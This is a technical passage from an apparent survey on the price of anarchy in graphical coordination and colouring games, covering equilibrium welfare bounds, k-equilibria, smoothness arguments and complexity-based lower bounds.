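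That result requires players who depend on many others. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, from October 2026, shows that the problem is easier when players depend on few. If each player depends on at most two others and c = 1/2, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall drops from 1/2 to about 0.12. If each depends on only one other, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an exact equilibrium. If only a player's average payoff has to be close to her best, another algorithm guarantees a shortfall of at most 4/27, about 0.15, for any number of neighbours and any cost.

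## Bounding the loss when neighbours want to match

Computing the worst equilibrium gives the price of anarchy of one game and can take exponential time. We can often bound the price of anarchy for a whole class of games without computing any equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another action, which gives one inequality per player and action. Adding up well-chosen inequalities gives a lower bound on the welfare of every equilibrium, which we compare with the highest welfare any profile could reach.

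### One inequality for each action

Davis and colleagues applied this method to local-interaction games in which neighbours get a positive payoff only if they choose the same action. With m actions, two neighbours who both choose action i get v_i each, and we number the actions so that v_1 ≤ v_2 ≤ … ≤ v_m. The worst price of anarchy over all graphs is exactly

v_m · (1/v_1 + 1/v_2 + … + 1/v_m).

For payoffs of 1 and 2 this is 2 × (1 + 1/2) = 3, and for payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 it is 5.5.

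No graph does worse. In any equilibrium, a player with d neighbours, n_i of whom play action i, could get v_i·n_i by playing i. Her payoff p is therefore at least v_i·n_i, so n_i ≤ p/v_i. Each neighbour plays exactly one action, so summing over all the actions gives d ≤ p·S, where S is the sum of the 1/v_i, and her payoff is at least d/S. If the graph has E edges, the players have 2E neighbours in total, so equilibrium welfare is at least 2E/S. No profile can have welfare above 2E·v_m, so the ratio is at most v_m·S.

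A graph reaches this bound only if every inequality in the proof is an equality, so each player must be indifferent among all the actions. If matching a neighbour is worth 1 on action A and 2 on action B, each player needs twice as many neighbours on A as on B. This happens when there are two sides of three players, every player is joined to every player on the other side, and two players on each side play A and one plays B. Each player then has two neighbours on A and one on B, and gets 2 from either action, so this is an equilibrium with welfare 12. If everyone played B, each player would match three neighbours for 2 each, and welfare would be 36.

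The price of anarchy is therefore 3 on this graph, compared with 2 for two players. With two players, a loss occurs at a pure equilibrium only when both choose A. On the larger graph, four of the nine edges also join players who don't match.

The ties are not essential. Suppose each side has 30 players, 20 playing A and 10 playing B, and we also pair up players on the same side who play the same action and join each pair by an edge. Each A player has 21 neighbours playing A and 10 playing B, so she gets 21 and would get 20 by switching. Each B player gets 22 and would get 20 by switching. Everyone strictly prefers her own action, but welfare is 1,280 against a maximum of 3,720, a ratio of about 2.9. Larger graphs of this kind bring the ratio as close to 3 as we like.

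The price of stability is always 1 in these games. If everyone plays the action with payoff v_m, welfare is as high as possible and nobody can gain by switching. Any loss therefore comes from players settling on a worse equilibrium.

Davis and colleagues also compared the graph with the two-player game, whose price of anarchy is v_m/v_1. On the worst graph, the price of anarchy is higher by at least m − 1 and is at most m times as large. It reaches m times when all the payoffs are equal. With ten equally good actions, two players lose nothing at any pure equilibrium. But on a graph with ten players on each side, there is an equilibrium where the players on each side all choose different actions, so every player matches only one of her ten neighbours and gets a tenth of what she could.

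Two players who randomise can do just as badly. In the game with payoffs of 1 and 2, they have an equilibrium in which each plays A with probability 2/3. Each then has an expected payoff of 2/3 instead of 2, again a ratio of 3. The proportions are the same in the graph with three players on each side, where two players on each side play A.

### Counting the actions

The formula of Davis and colleagues applies only when every edge carries the same game. In practice, some ties matter more than others and people have favourite actions. The model with divided edge values, from the section on players improving in turn, allows for both, with personal preferences as private payoffs. In this section, every edge rewards matching and all players have the same m actions.

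*Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2014) gives the example of firms choosing where to locate. Each firm gets 1 for being in its favourite place, which is different for every firm, and 1 for every other firm in the same place. If ten firms each stay in their favourite place, welfare is 10. This is an equilibrium, because a firm that moved to join another would gain 1 and lose 1. If they all chose one firm's favourite place, each would get 9 from the others and that firm would get 1 more, for a welfare of 91. The price of anarchy in this example is therefore at least 9.1.

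In this model the price of anarchy is at most the number of actions, m. In equilibrium, a player's payoff is at least what she would get from any of the m actions with her neighbours' actions fixed, so m times her payoff is at least the sum of her payoffs from all m actions. Each neighbour plays exactly one action, so this sum includes the player's share of every one of her edges once, along with all her private payoffs. Adding up over the players, m times the equilibrium welfare is at least the total value of all edges and all private payoffs, and no profile's welfare can exceed that total. For the ten firms, the bound is 10.

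Anshelevich and Sekar's version of this bound holds however the players divide the value of an edge. In *A Unified Framework for Strong Price of Anarchy in Clustering Games*, Feldman and Friedler obtained the same bound for games in which some edges reward matching and others reward differing, where players split the value of each edge equally and have no private payoffs.

### The densest part of the graph

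A bound based on the number of actions can greatly overstate the loss. If the ten firms form a ring and each benefits only from its two neighbours, the bound is still 10, even though no firm can get more than 3. With a thousand firms and a thousand places, the bound would be 1,000.

Kleer and Schäfer (2023), in *Topological Bounds on the Price of Anarchy of Clustering Games on Networks*, proved a bound that depends on the graph instead. For any group of players, divide the number of edges inside the group by the number of players in it. The density ρ(G) of the graph G is the largest value of this ratio over all groups. Let σ measure how unevenly players divide the value of an edge, as the larger share divided by the smaller one on the most uneven edge. Equal shares give σ = 1, and a split of two thirds to one third gives σ = 2. If the game has a pure equilibrium and every player gets something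 from each of her edges, the price of anarchy is at most

1 + (1 + σ)·ρ(G).

The proof again uses the fact that no player gains by switching actions at equilibrium. On an edge of value w, the player with the lower payoff could copy the other's action and get at least w/(1 + σ), so w is at most (1 + σ) times her payoff. Each player could also switch to her action in the profile with the highest welfare, so her equilibrium payoff is at least her private payoff in that profile. The highest welfare is at most the sum of these private payoffs and all the edge values, so it is at most the equilibrium welfare plus (1 + σ) times the sum, over all edges, of the lower of the two players' payoffs.

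It remains to show that this last sum is at most ρ(G) times the equilibrium welfare. Kleer and Schäfer use a linear programme, but there is also a direct argument. Suppose payoffs are non-negative whole numbers. For each positive whole number t, the number of edges among the players with payoff at least t is at most ρ(G) times the number of those players. Summing over t counts each edge as many times as the lower of its two players' payoffs and each player as many times as her own payoff, which gives the inequality. The same argument works for fractional payoffs if t increases in smaller steps.

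For some common graphs, this gives the following upper bounds:

| Graph | Density | Equal shares | Shares of 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree | below 1 | 3 | 4 |
| ring | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| planar, without triangles | below 2 | 5 | 7 |
| planar | below 3 | 7 | 10 |
| complete graph of 10 players | 4.5 | 10 | 14.5 |

A planar graph, such as a square grid, can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. Neither bound is always better. For example, on the complete graph with five actions, counting the actions gives a bound of 5.

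With equal shares, 1 + 2ρ(G) is the exact worst case for every graph, not only for some graph of each density. For example, suppose ten players form a ring and every edge has value 2, so each player gets 1 from each match. Each player also gets a private payoff of 1 from either of two actions, one that nobody else favours and one that everyone favours. If all the players choose their own favourites, each gets 1. Switching to the common action or copying a neighbour would also give a player 1, so this is an equilibrium with welfare 10. If they all choose the common action, each gets 1 + 2 = 3 and welfare is 30.

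Uneven shares increase the loss because a player with a small share needs only a small private payoff to forgo a valuable match. Suppose two players each have an edge to the same 1,000 others, every edge has value 1, and the two take three quarters of each edge's value. Each of the 1,000 gets a private payoff of 1/4 from her own favourite action and the same from a common action. For each of the two, both payoffs are 3/4. Everyone choosing her own favourite is again an equilibrium, with welfare 251.5. If everyone chooses the common action instead, matches add 2,000, so the ratio is almost 9. With equal shares, the bound for this graph would be just under 5.

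If some player gets nothing from one of her edges, σ is infinite and the bound by density gives no guarantee, but the bound by the number of actions still holds. A game of this kind may also have no pure equilibrium when the split is uneven. Anshelevich and Sekar therefore give an algorithm that always finds a profile in which no player can more than double her payoff by switching. For any number of actions, the profile's welfare is at least 50% of the maximum if shares are equal, 40% if σ = 2 and 15% if σ = 10.

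They also show that a planner can pay players to keep to the profile with the highest welfare. If the algorithm's profile reaches a fraction r of the maximum welfare, the payments total at most r times that maximum. So stabilising the best profile costs little when the algorithm does badly. If the algorithm reaches only a fifth of the maximum welfare, for example, the planner has to pay at most a fifth of it.

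Edges that reward neighbours for choosing differently add little to the loss. Kleer and Schäfer proved that with equal shares the price of anarchy is at most 2 + 2ρ, where ρ is the density of the graph formed by only the edges that reward matching. For every graph, some choice of values and private payoffs makes the price of anarchy at least 1 + 2ρ.

### Random graphs

Suppose we join each pair of n players with probability d/n for a fixed d, so that players have about d neighbours on average for any n. As n grows, the density of this graph approaches a constant that depends only on d. With equal shares, the worst price of anarchy therefore also approaches a constant, even if the number of actions grows with n. When d = 4, the whole graph has about two edges per player, so this constant is at least 5.

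By contrast, Kleer and Schäfer proved that on dense random graphs, where each pair of players is joined with a fixed probability q, the worst price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of actions, even without private payoffs. They pick m separate pairs of neighbours and give each pair its own action. The edge inside a pair has value 2, other edges among these 2m players have value 1, and all remaining edges have value 0. Each player in a pair gets 1 from her partner. If she switched to another pair's action, she would match at most two players for 1/2 each, so she cannot gain.

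Welfare at this equilibrium is 2m. If everyone chose the same action, welfare would be the total value of the edges among the 2m players, which is 2m from the pairs plus about 2qm(m − 1) from the other edges. The ratio of the second welfare to the first is about 1 + q(m − 1). With ten actions, this is about 5.5 for q = 1/2 and exactly 10 on a complete graph, which equals the upper bound given by the number of actions.

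These are worst cases in which an adversary chooses the edge values after seeing the graph, so typical values on a random graph may lead to much smaller losses. Kleer and Schäfer leave open what happens between the sparse and dense cases.

### When players have different actions

These bounds all rely on a player being able to gain by copying a neighbour, and they fail in games where she can't. Suppose three players share a value of 1 only if all three choose the same action. If they choose three different actions, nobody can gain by switching alone, and welfare is 0. The same happens with two players if matching on one action is worth 0, matching on the other is worth 1, and both choose the first. The formula of Davis and colleagues is consistent with this, since it grows without limit as v_1 approaches 0.

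A more common obstacle is that players have different actions to choose from. For example, people may have access to different mobile networks. Suppose one player can choose a or c, another can choose b or c, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If they play a and b, neither gains by switching to c alone, so this is an equilibrium with welfare 0. Both playing c gives welfare 2, so the price of anarchy is infinite.

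Apt and colleagues showed that this can happen on every graph with at least one edge. If each player has one action that nobody else has and one that everybody has, then every player choosing the action only she has is an equilibrium with welfare 0.

This construction uses more actions than there are players, but far fewer are enough. Suppose the graph is coloured so that no two neighbours have the same colour, and each player can choose between her own colour and one common extra action. If everyone plays her colour, no neighbours match, and nobody can create a match by switching alone. The loss can therefore be infinite with only three actions on a bipartite graph, such as a tree or a grid. With fewer actions than the minimum number of colours for such a colouring, some neighbours always match, so the loss is finite if all matches are worth the same.

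When neighbours want to match, the loss is no longer always bounded on sparse random graphs. Kleer and Schäfer proved that for any fixed number of actions of three or more, the price of anarchy is almost certainly infinite on large random graphs where the average player has fewer neighbours than some constant. On dense random graphs it is bounded if all matches are worth the same. This is because with n players and m actions, at least n/m players must choose the same action, and in a dense random graph any group that large contains a fixed fraction of all the edges.

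Rahn and Schäfer (2015), in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games*, show that the price of anarchy stays unbounded no matter how players divide the value of an edge. A planner can, however, reduce the loss by fixing the actions of a few players. For any target profile, the planner can choose k of the n players and make them play their part in it so that every equilibrium the others reach has at least k/n of the target's welfare. No better guarantee is possible in general.

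The planner should choose the k players with the highest payoffs in the target profile and fix their actions to those in the target. Once the other players reach an equilibrium, each of them gets at least what the target gives her from her edges to the fixed players, since she could get that much by playing her target action. The fixed players get from one another what they would get in the target. Both ends of an edge receive the same amount, so these payoffs add up to at least the fixed players' total payoff in the target. That is at least k/n of the target's total payoff, because the fixed players have the k highest payoffs.

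If there are no private payoffs, the planner can later release these players without lowering welfare. Welfare is then twice the potential function from the section on players improving in turn, so it can only rise as they improve. With private payoffs, welfare may fall after the release. For example, if a match gives two players 1 each, one of them may leave it for a private payoff of 1.5, which lowers welfare from 2 to 1.5.

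### When neighbours can switch together

The two players with actions {a, c} and {b, c} are stuck only because neither can gain by switching alone. Both would gain by switching to c together. A k-equilibrium is a profile in which no group of at most k players can all gain by changing their actions together. A 1-equilibrium is an ordinary pure equilibrium, and an n-equilibrium is a strong equilibrium.

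If a game has a k-equilibrium for some k ≥ 2, that equilibrium's welfare is within a factor of 2(n − 1)/(k − 1) of the maximum. Apt and colleagues proved this for games where every match is worth 1 to each player, and Rahn and Schäfer extended it to weighted edges and private payoffs. When matches are worth 1, the proof starts with any group of k players. If they all switched from the equilibrium to their actions in the best profile, at least one would not gain, so her equilibrium payoff is at least the number of matches she has inside the group in the best profile. We then remove her and repeat the argument with the remaining k − 1 players until nobody is left. Each match inside the group counts once, when the first of its two players is removed. The group's total equilibrium payoff is therefore at least the number of matches inside the group in the best profile.

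We now average over all groups of k players. Each player belongs to a fraction k/n of the groups, and each pair of players to a fraction k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)). The number of matches in the best profile is half its welfare, so k/n times the equilibrium welfare is at least k(k − 1)/(2n(n − 1)) times the maximum welfare. Rearranging gives the bound.

For 100 players, the worst price of anarchy lies between these values:

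| Largest group that can switch together | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 197 | 198 |
| 10 | 21 | 22 |
| 25 | 7.25 | 8.25 |
| 50 | 3.04 | 4.04 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

The lower values come from a graph with a core of k players who are neighbours of everybody, while the other n − k players are neighbours only of the core. Core players choose between a and c, and the others choose between b and c. With 100 players and a core of 10, suppose the core plays a and everyone else plays b. Each core player matches the nine others in the core. If she joined a group of ten switching to c, she would have at most nine matches there, so she would not gain. A group without core players would gain nothing because it has no edges inside it. Welfare is 90, but it would be 1,890, or 21 times as much, if everyone chose c.

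Even a strong equilibrium can lose half the welfare. Take four players on a path, where the first can play only a, the second a or b, the third b or c, and the fourth only c. If the two in the middle both play b, each gets 1 and the players at the ends get 0. The middle players could instead match their outer neighbours, which would raise the welfare from 2 to 4, but they would still get 1 each, so they have no reason to change.

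The loss can also be bounded using Δ, the largest number of neighbours any player has. Kleer and Schäfer proved that for every k ≥ 2, the price of anarchy of k-equilibria is at most 2Δ when players have no private payoffs and divide edge values equally. If two neighbours match in the best profile, at least one of them must get at least half the value of their edge in any k-equilibrium, since otherwise both could gain by switching together to their strategies in the best profile. If we assign each such edge to a player who gets at least that much, no player is assigned more than Δ edges, and each edge is worth at most twice her payoff. The best profile's total value is therefore at most 2Δ times the equilibrium's. With a million players who each have at most five neighbours, the bound is 10 even if only pairs can switch together, while the bound in terms of n is about two million.

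For groups of a fixed size, the loss can grow with Δ, reaching as much as Δ/(k − 1) − 1. On sparse random graphs, where a few players have many more neighbours than average, the worst loss grows slowly, in proportion to ln n/ln ln n. It stays constant if all matches are worth the same and the players' action sets are random, with some fixed chance that any two players share an action.

The bounds apply only if a k-equilibrium exists. When all matches are worth 1, a 2-equilibrium always exists, but Apt and colleagues constructed a game with ten players and four actions that has no 3-equilibrium. With weighted edges, even a 2-equilibrium may not exist, and Rahn and Schäfer proved that deciding whether a k-equilibrium exists is NP-complete for every fixed k ≥ 2. On trees, a strong equilibrium always exists, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one by picking a root, treating the game as one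 in which players move in order from the root outwards, and working backwards from the last movers.

On any graph, an equilibrium that withstands groups of every size exists if players join a group switch only when it more than doubles their payoffs. Such a switch raises the group's total payoff by more than its original amount. The players outside can lose at most what they were getting from matches with the group, which is no more than the group itself was getting. Total welfare therefore rises with every switch, so the switching must stop. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the bound doubles to 4(n − 1)/(k − 1), which is 4 when groups of any size can switch.

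Checking whether a profile is a strong equilibrium takes polynomial time in coordination games, although it is co-NP-complete in general graphical games. If a group can gain by switching, its members who move to the same action can gain without the rest, so we can check one action at a time. For each action, we start with all the players who could switch to it and repeatedly remove anyone who would not gain if all the remaining ones switched. Removing a player never makes the switch more attractive to the others, so nobody we remove could belong to a group that gains by switching to that action. If any players are left at the end, they can all gain by switching together. If none are left for any action, the profile is a strong equilibrium.

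Limiting the size of the group to k makes the check hard again if k is part of the input. Suppose each player gets k − 2 from her current action, and a new action brings her 1 for every neighbour who switches to it with her. A group of at most k players then gains by switching only if it has exactly k members who are all neighbours of one another, so finding such a group means finding a clique of size k.

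## Bounding the loss when neighbours want to differ

In a k-colouring game, the two players on an edge each receive its weight if they choose different colours. The price of anarchy is at most k/(k − 1), which is 2 for two colours, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. This bound falls as the number of colours grows, whereas a larger choice of actions can make equilibria worse when neighbours want to match. The general bound for matching with ten actions is 10.

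### What every player can secure

Suppose a player's edges have total weight W and her neighbours' colours are fixed. Across the k colours she could choose, she matches each neighbour exactly once and receives that edge's weight the other k − 1 times. Her k possible payoffs therefore average (k − 1)W/k. At equilibrium no other colour would give her a higher payoff, so she gets at least this average. No profile can give her more than W, so summing over players shows that the highest welfare is at most k/(k − 1) times the welfare of any equilibrium.

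The proof for matching uses the same sum, but a player gets a payoff from each neighbour in only one of the m attempts. According to *Price of Anarchy for Graph Coloring Games with Concave Payoff* (2015), Hoefer proved the bound for colouring games in 2007. *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings* (2013) also proves it.

The four-player cycle A, B, C, D from the section on the best and the worst equilibrium reaches the bound with two colours. In its worst equilibrium, A and B choose one colour and C and D choose the other. Each player has one neighbour of each colour, so nobody gains by switching. This equilibrium cuts two of the four edges, while alternating colours would cut all four.

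The same idea works for any k. There are k players on each of two sides, and each player is joined to everyone on the other side. If each side uses all k colours, every player has one neighbour of each colour and so no reason to switch. With three colours, this equilibrium cuts 6 of the 9 edges, although two colours would be enough to cut all of them.

These examples rely on ties, but requiring strict preferences barely reduces the loss. Suppose each side of a bipartite graph has ten players of colour 0 and ten of colour 1. If each player has edges to all ten players of the other colour on the opposite side and to nine of the ten players of her own colour there, she strictly prefers to keep her colour. This equilibrium cuts 10 of every 19 edges, while the optimum cuts them all, so the ratio is 1.9.

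On many graphs the loss is smaller than the bound. If every player has fewer than k neighbours, each can find a colour that no neighbour uses, so every equilibrium cuts every edge and there is no loss. On a triangle with two colours, every equilibrium cuts two edges, the most possible, so the price of anarchy is 1. Computing the exact price of anarchy for a given graph requires finding its worst equilibrium, which is NP-hard.

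If players also have favourite colours, the bound of Kleer and Schäfer for games that mix matching and differing is 2 for any number of colours, because no edge rewards matching.

### Groups can upset the best colouring

Welfare is twice the potential, so the best colouring is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1. With two colours, no group of players can all gain by switching from the best colouring together. With three or more colours, a group sometimes can, even when all edges have equal weight. *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (Gogoi, 2026) gives a counterexample for every k ≥ 3. This disproves a conjecture about the equal-weight case, for which *Symbiosis as a systemic catalyst and the impossibility of coalitions* (Palma, Rizzo and Mocenni, 2026) gives an incorrect proof.

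For three colours, Gogoi's graph has 91 players and 2,055 edges, and an optimal colouring leaves 24 edges uncut. Of these, 16 lie inside a group of 16 players and 8 join the group to outsiders. The whole group can change colours so that every edge inside it is cut and 24 edges to outsiders are uncut. This colouring is also optimal, since it leaves the same number of edges uncut. But a cut edge inside the group adds 1 to the payoffs of two members, while a cut edge to an outsider adds 1 to the payoff of only one. The group therefore gains 32 from the edges inside it and loses 16 from those to outsiders, with each member exactly 1 better off, and the outsiders lose 16 in total.

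The other 75 players ensure that the colouring is optimal. They form three blocks of 25, with an edge between any two players in different blocks. Any colouring with fewer than 25 uncut edges must give each block its own colour, and Gogoi then shows by counting that at least 24 edges remain uncut.

Earlier work showed that, with equal weights, no group of up to seven players can change colours together from the best colouring so that every member gains. The same holds for groups of any size if nobody has more than 2k − 1 neighbours.

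### Players who ignore small gains

Suppose players switch only if this multiplies their payoff by more than 1 + ε, so that play can stop at an approximate equilibrium. Let u be a player's payoff there. Each of the other k − 1 colours would pay her at most (1 + ε)u, and her own pays exactly u. The k payoffs still add up to (k − 1)W, so

(k − 1)W ≤ u + (k − 1)(1 + ε)u = (k + (k − 1)ε)u.

Dividing by (k − 1)u shows that W/u, and therefore the price of anarchy, is at most k/(k − 1) + ε. With two colours and a threshold of 10%, the bound is 2.1.

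Bilò, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Performance of Mildly Greedy Players in k-Coloring Games* that this bound is exact for every k and ε. They treat the edge weights as the unknowns of a linear programme that makes the equilibrium as bad as possible relative to the optimum. By linear programming duality, suitable multipliers for the equilibrium conditions give a limit on how bad it can be. They set all the multipliers equal, which amounts to the averaging above.

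For two colours, their worst case is again the four-player cycle, now with weight 1 on the two cut edges and 1 + ε on the other two. Each player gets 1 and would get exactly 1 + ε by switching, so she stays. The cut has weight 2 out of a possible 4 + 2ε, so the ratio is 2 + ε.

Approximate equilibria matter here because finding an exact one is PLS-complete, even with two colours. For that case, Bilò and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm by Caragiannis and Jiang that finds a profile in which no player can multiply her payoff by more than 2.7371 by switching colour. With ε = 1.7371, the bound guarantees that this profile's welfare is within a factor of about 3.74 of the maximum. Colouring everyone at random achieves a better factor of 2 on average, but it may leave some players with much more to gain by switching.

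### Stopping after one round

Players may also stop before they reach any equilibrium. Suppose each gets a single turn, in a fixed order, to switch to her best colour. With two colours the result can be arbitrarily bad. Put 101 players on a path, all with the same colour, make each edge slightly heavier than the one before, and let the players move in order along the path. The first player switches and cuts her edge. The second now has a cut edge behind her and a heavier uncut edge ahead, so she switches too, which uncuts the first edge. Everyone up to the hundredth player does the same, so only the last of the 100 edges ends up cut.

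If players ignore gains below 1%, the second player stays where she is. The third has no cut edges, so she switches. The fourth stays, and the pattern continues along the path until all 100 edges are cut.

Bilò and colleagues studied how much this kind of restraint helps in general. The table shows the worst ratio of the highest welfare to the welfare reached. The fourth column gives the best guarantee that they or earlier researchers proved for any threshold.

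| Colours | Worst exact equilibrium | After one round, ε = 0 | After one round, best guarantee | ε for the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | infinite | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.69 | about 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.99 | about 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 to 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 to 0.14 |

With two colours, players do best by this measure if they move only when they can more than double their payoffs. With five or more colours, the guarantee after one round is k/(k − 2) for small thresholds and k/(k − 1) + ε for larger ones, so ignoring small gains does not improve it. The value k/(k − 2) is exact for ε = 0. For small positive thresholds and three or more colours, the true worst case is open, so ignoring small gains might help more than the table shows.

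The order of moves also matters. Anshelevich, Postl and Wexler (2013) proved in *Assignment Games with Conflicts* that, for a wide class of potential games, players reach a good profile quickly if the one with the most to gain always moves next. In a colouring game, let T be the total weight of the edges and D the amount by which the cut falls short of (k − 1)/k times T. If each player alone switched to a random colour while the others kept theirs, the players' expected payoffs would add up to 2(k − 1)/k times T. Their current payoffs add up to twice the cut, so their possible gains total at least 2D, and one of the n players can gain at least 2D/n. That player's move raises the cut by the amount gained, so D falls to at most 1 − 2/n times its previous value.

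With 1,000 players and two colours, the cut is therefore at least 49.5% of the total weight after 2,303 moves, however large the weights are. It never falls below that share afterwards, because every improving move increases the cut. Reaching an equilibrium may still take exponentially many more moves.

### The smoothness method

The averaging proof uses the equilibrium condition only to compare a player's payoff with her expected payoff from a random colour. Roughgarden turned arguments of this type into a general method in 2009 and published the full version, *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, in 2015.

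Write W(s) for the welfare of profile s and u_i(t_i, s_−i) for the payoff of player i if she alone switches from s to her action in another profile t. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two profiles s and t,

sum over all players i of u_i(t_i, s_−i) ≥ λ·W(t) − μ·W(s).

The left side is the sum of the payoffs each player would get by switching alone from s to her strategy in t. If s is a pure equilibrium and t is the profile with the highest welfare, no player gains from such a switch, so W(s) is at least the left side. Hence W(s) ≥ λ·W(t) − μ·W(s), and rearranging gives a price of anarchy of at most (1 + μ)/λ.

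The inequality must hold for every profile s, including those that are not equilibria. This is more than the bound on pure equilibria needs, but it lets us average over profiles, so the same bound covers much less orderly play:

- In a mixed equilibrium, players randomise independently and nobody can raise her expected payoff by changing her own probabilities.
- In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile at random and privately tells each player her action, and nobody gains by disobeying.
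- In a coarse correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by committing to one fixed action before the mediator draws the profile.

Every mixed equilibrium is a correlated one, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one. In each, a player's expected payoff is at least what she would get by always playing her action in t. Adding this up over the players and averaging the smoothness inequality over the random profile gives the same bound, (1 + μ)/λ.

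Coarse correlated equilibria also describe players who learn from experience. A player's regret is the average payoff she would have had from always playing the best single action, given what the others did, minus her actual average payoff. Simple learning algorithms make regret tend to 0 as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other players do. If all players use one, their average welfare eventually meets the smoothness bound, even if their choices never settle down. The bound is therefore useful even though a pure equilibrium may not exist or may take too long to find.

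The price of anarchy can be higher when it covers more than pure equilibria. On a single edge with two colours, both pure equilibria are optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1. But if both players choose their colours by tossing fair coins, neither can do better by switching to a fixed colour, and they differ only half the time. This mixed equilibrium has half the optimal welfare in expectation. Smoothness bounds also apply to mixed equilibria, so no smoothness argument can prove a bound below 2 for this game.

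### Two tests on the cut game

The single edge also shows how much the choice of deviation matters. Call the players P and Q, and let t be the best profile in which P plays 0 and Q plays 1. The opposite profile, where P plays 1 and Q plays 0, also has welfare 2, but if either player switches alone to her colour in t, they clash. The left side of the inequality is then 0, so λ can be at most μ. If both play 0, the current welfare is 0. Only Q has a different colour in t, and she gets 1 by switching to it, so 1 ≥ 2λ and λ is at most 1/2. The bound (1 + μ)/λ is therefore at least 3.

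The values λ = μ = 1/2 work for two colours on every graph. Suppose t cuts an edge that s does not. Its two players have the same colour in s, so exactly one of them would cut the edge by switching to her colour in t, and this satisfies the inequality for that edge. For all other edges the right side is 0 or negative. The argument that considers deviations to the best profile therefore proves a bound of 3, although the true price of anarchy is 2.

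Anshelevich and colleagues get the true value by letting each player deviate to a random colour instead. Whatever the others do, she then expects half the weight of her edges, so the expected payoffs from deviating add up to at least half the highest welfare. This gives λ = 1/2 and μ = 0, hence a bound of 2. They call a game semi-smooth if the smoothness inequality holds when each player has a single randomised deviation, fixed in advance. Bounds proved this way also apply to coarse correlated equilibria and to learning. With k colours the same deviation gives λ = (k − 1)/k, so learning players also lose at most a factor of k/(k − 1) in the long run.

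The first argument gives a bound of 3 rather than 2 because it compares each player's payoff only with what she would get by playing her colour in t. Suppose P and Q play (1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1) for a third of the time each. Each player gets 1/3 on average. P would also get 1/3 if she always played 0, her colour in t, and so would Q if she always played 1. The welfare is 2/3, a third of the maximum, so no argument that uses only this comparison can prove a bound below 3. But P would get 2/3 by always playing 1, and Q by always playing 0, so this is not a coarse correlated equilibrium. The random deviation rules out this distribution because it includes both colours.

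Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, proved that this holds in general. The best bound from comparing players with a single optimal profile is exactly the price of anarchy for a larger set of distributions, in which the players have no regret towards that profile in total, although some may have regret individually. Giving each player her own multiplier in the inequality can sharpen the bound, which falls from about 1.77 to 1.63 in a two-job scheduling game they describe. Separate multipliers would not help with P and Q, since neither has any regret towards t.

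Letting the deviation depend on more information can give a stronger bound, but the bound then covers fewer kinds of equilibrium. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012) uses a conditional form of smoothness, in which the deviation may depend on the player's own current action. The resulting bound holds for correlated equilibria but may fail for coarse correlated ones. If the deviation may depend on everyone's actions, the bound covers only pure equilibria. The next section uses another variant, local smoothness, for opinions that vary continuously.

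Even with the best deviation, a smoothness argument cannot prove a bound lower than the loss at the worst coarse correlated equilibrium. Roughgarden gives the example of players who choose between parallel links whose delay grows linearly with their load. The price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 4/3, but some mixed equilibria are worse, so no smoothness argument can prove 4/3.

The same happens with approximate equilibria of colouring games. Smoothness with a random deviation gives a bound of (1 + ε)k/(k − 1), which for two colours is 2 + 2ε instead of the 2 + ε that holds for pure equilibria. The bound 2 + 2ε is tight for coarse correlated play. On a single edge, let both players use each colour half the time, but correlate their choices so that they differ with probability only 1/(2(1 + ε)). Switching to a fixed colour would give either player an expected payoff of 1/2, which is 1 +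 ε times her current payoff.

A planner may also measure something other than the sum of what the players receive. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, showed that the standard method overestimates the price of anarchy if the players' costs always add up to more than the cost the planner measures. They corrected this by adding the difference between the two costs to the method's inequality.

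### Lower bounds from computational hardness

The four-player cycle is an example in which the price of anarchy can reach 2. *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2014) derives lower bounds from the difficulty of computing good solutions, without constructing a bad equilibrium.

Suppose every game in a class has a pure equilibrium, and we can check in polynomial time whether a profile is one and compute its welfare. If it is NP-hard to distinguish games in the class whose highest welfare is at least V from those where it is at most V/ρ, then the price of anarchy of the class is at least ρ, unless NP = co-NP.

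To see why, assume that the price of anarchy is below ρ. If a game's highest welfare is at least V, all its equilibria have welfare above V/ρ. If its highest welfare is at most V/ρ, no equilibrium has welfare above V/ρ. Any equilibrium is therefore a short proof of which case holds. An NP-complete problem would then have short proofs for its "no" answers as well as its "yes" answers, so NP would equal co-NP.

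Roughgarden states this for congestion games, where players choose resources whose cost depends on how many others use them, but cut games also meet the conditions. It is NP-hard to approximate the largest cut within any factor below 17/16, a result that builds on work by Håstad. The price of anarchy of cut games is therefore at least 1.0625 if NP ≠ co-NP. This is far below 2, and better hardness results could not close the gap, because Goemans and Williamson's algorithm always finds a cut with at least 87.8% of the largest possible weight. The argument therefore cannot give more than about 1.14 unless P = NP.

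However, the weaker bound applies to many more games. The argument does not depend on how payoffs are defined, so it covers any game whose profiles are the cuts of a graph and that meets the same conditions. A planner might change players' payoffs to encourage large cuts, for example with taxes or subsidies. If NP ≠ co-NP, no such scheme that meets these conditions can guarantee that every equilibrium is within a factor smaller than 17/16 of the largest cut.

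Roughgarden proves similar results for games that may have no pure equilibrium. The results for correlated equilibria rely only on P ≠ NP, because an algorithm can compute a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. Those for approximate mixed equilibria rely on the assumption that PPAD does not contain all of NP. Both require a polynomial number of actions and a fast way to compute expected payoffs and expected welfare. Polymatrix games satisfy this, since a player's expected payoff is a sum over her edges.

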